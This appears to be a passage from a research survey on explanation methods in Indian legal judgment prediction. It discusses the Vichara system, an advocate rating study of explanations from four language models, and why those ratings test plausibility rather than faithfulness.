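Recent Indian systems write explanations instead of highlighting text. *Vichara* uses a language model to extract the individual rulings in a judgment and summarise what the present court decided. It predicts from this summary whether the appeal succeeded. It then gives the model the prediction and the extracted material and asks for a five-part explanation, from the facts to the conclusion. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models on a 1–5 scale for clarity, the link between facts and outcome, and usefulness. *Vichara* credits INLegalLlama (2025) with more coherent explanations.

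All of these are forms of plausibility or perceived usefulness. The advocates could judge whether an explanation made legal sense, but not whether it described how the system had reached its prediction. It may not, because the language model already has the prediction when it writes the explanation and can justify it with points that played no part in the prediction. Faithfulness would need a separate test, as it would for the written explanations in Pawar and colleagues' study. In *Vichara*, a researcher could alter one of the extracted rulings that the explanation relies on, rerun the later steps, and see whether the prediction changes.
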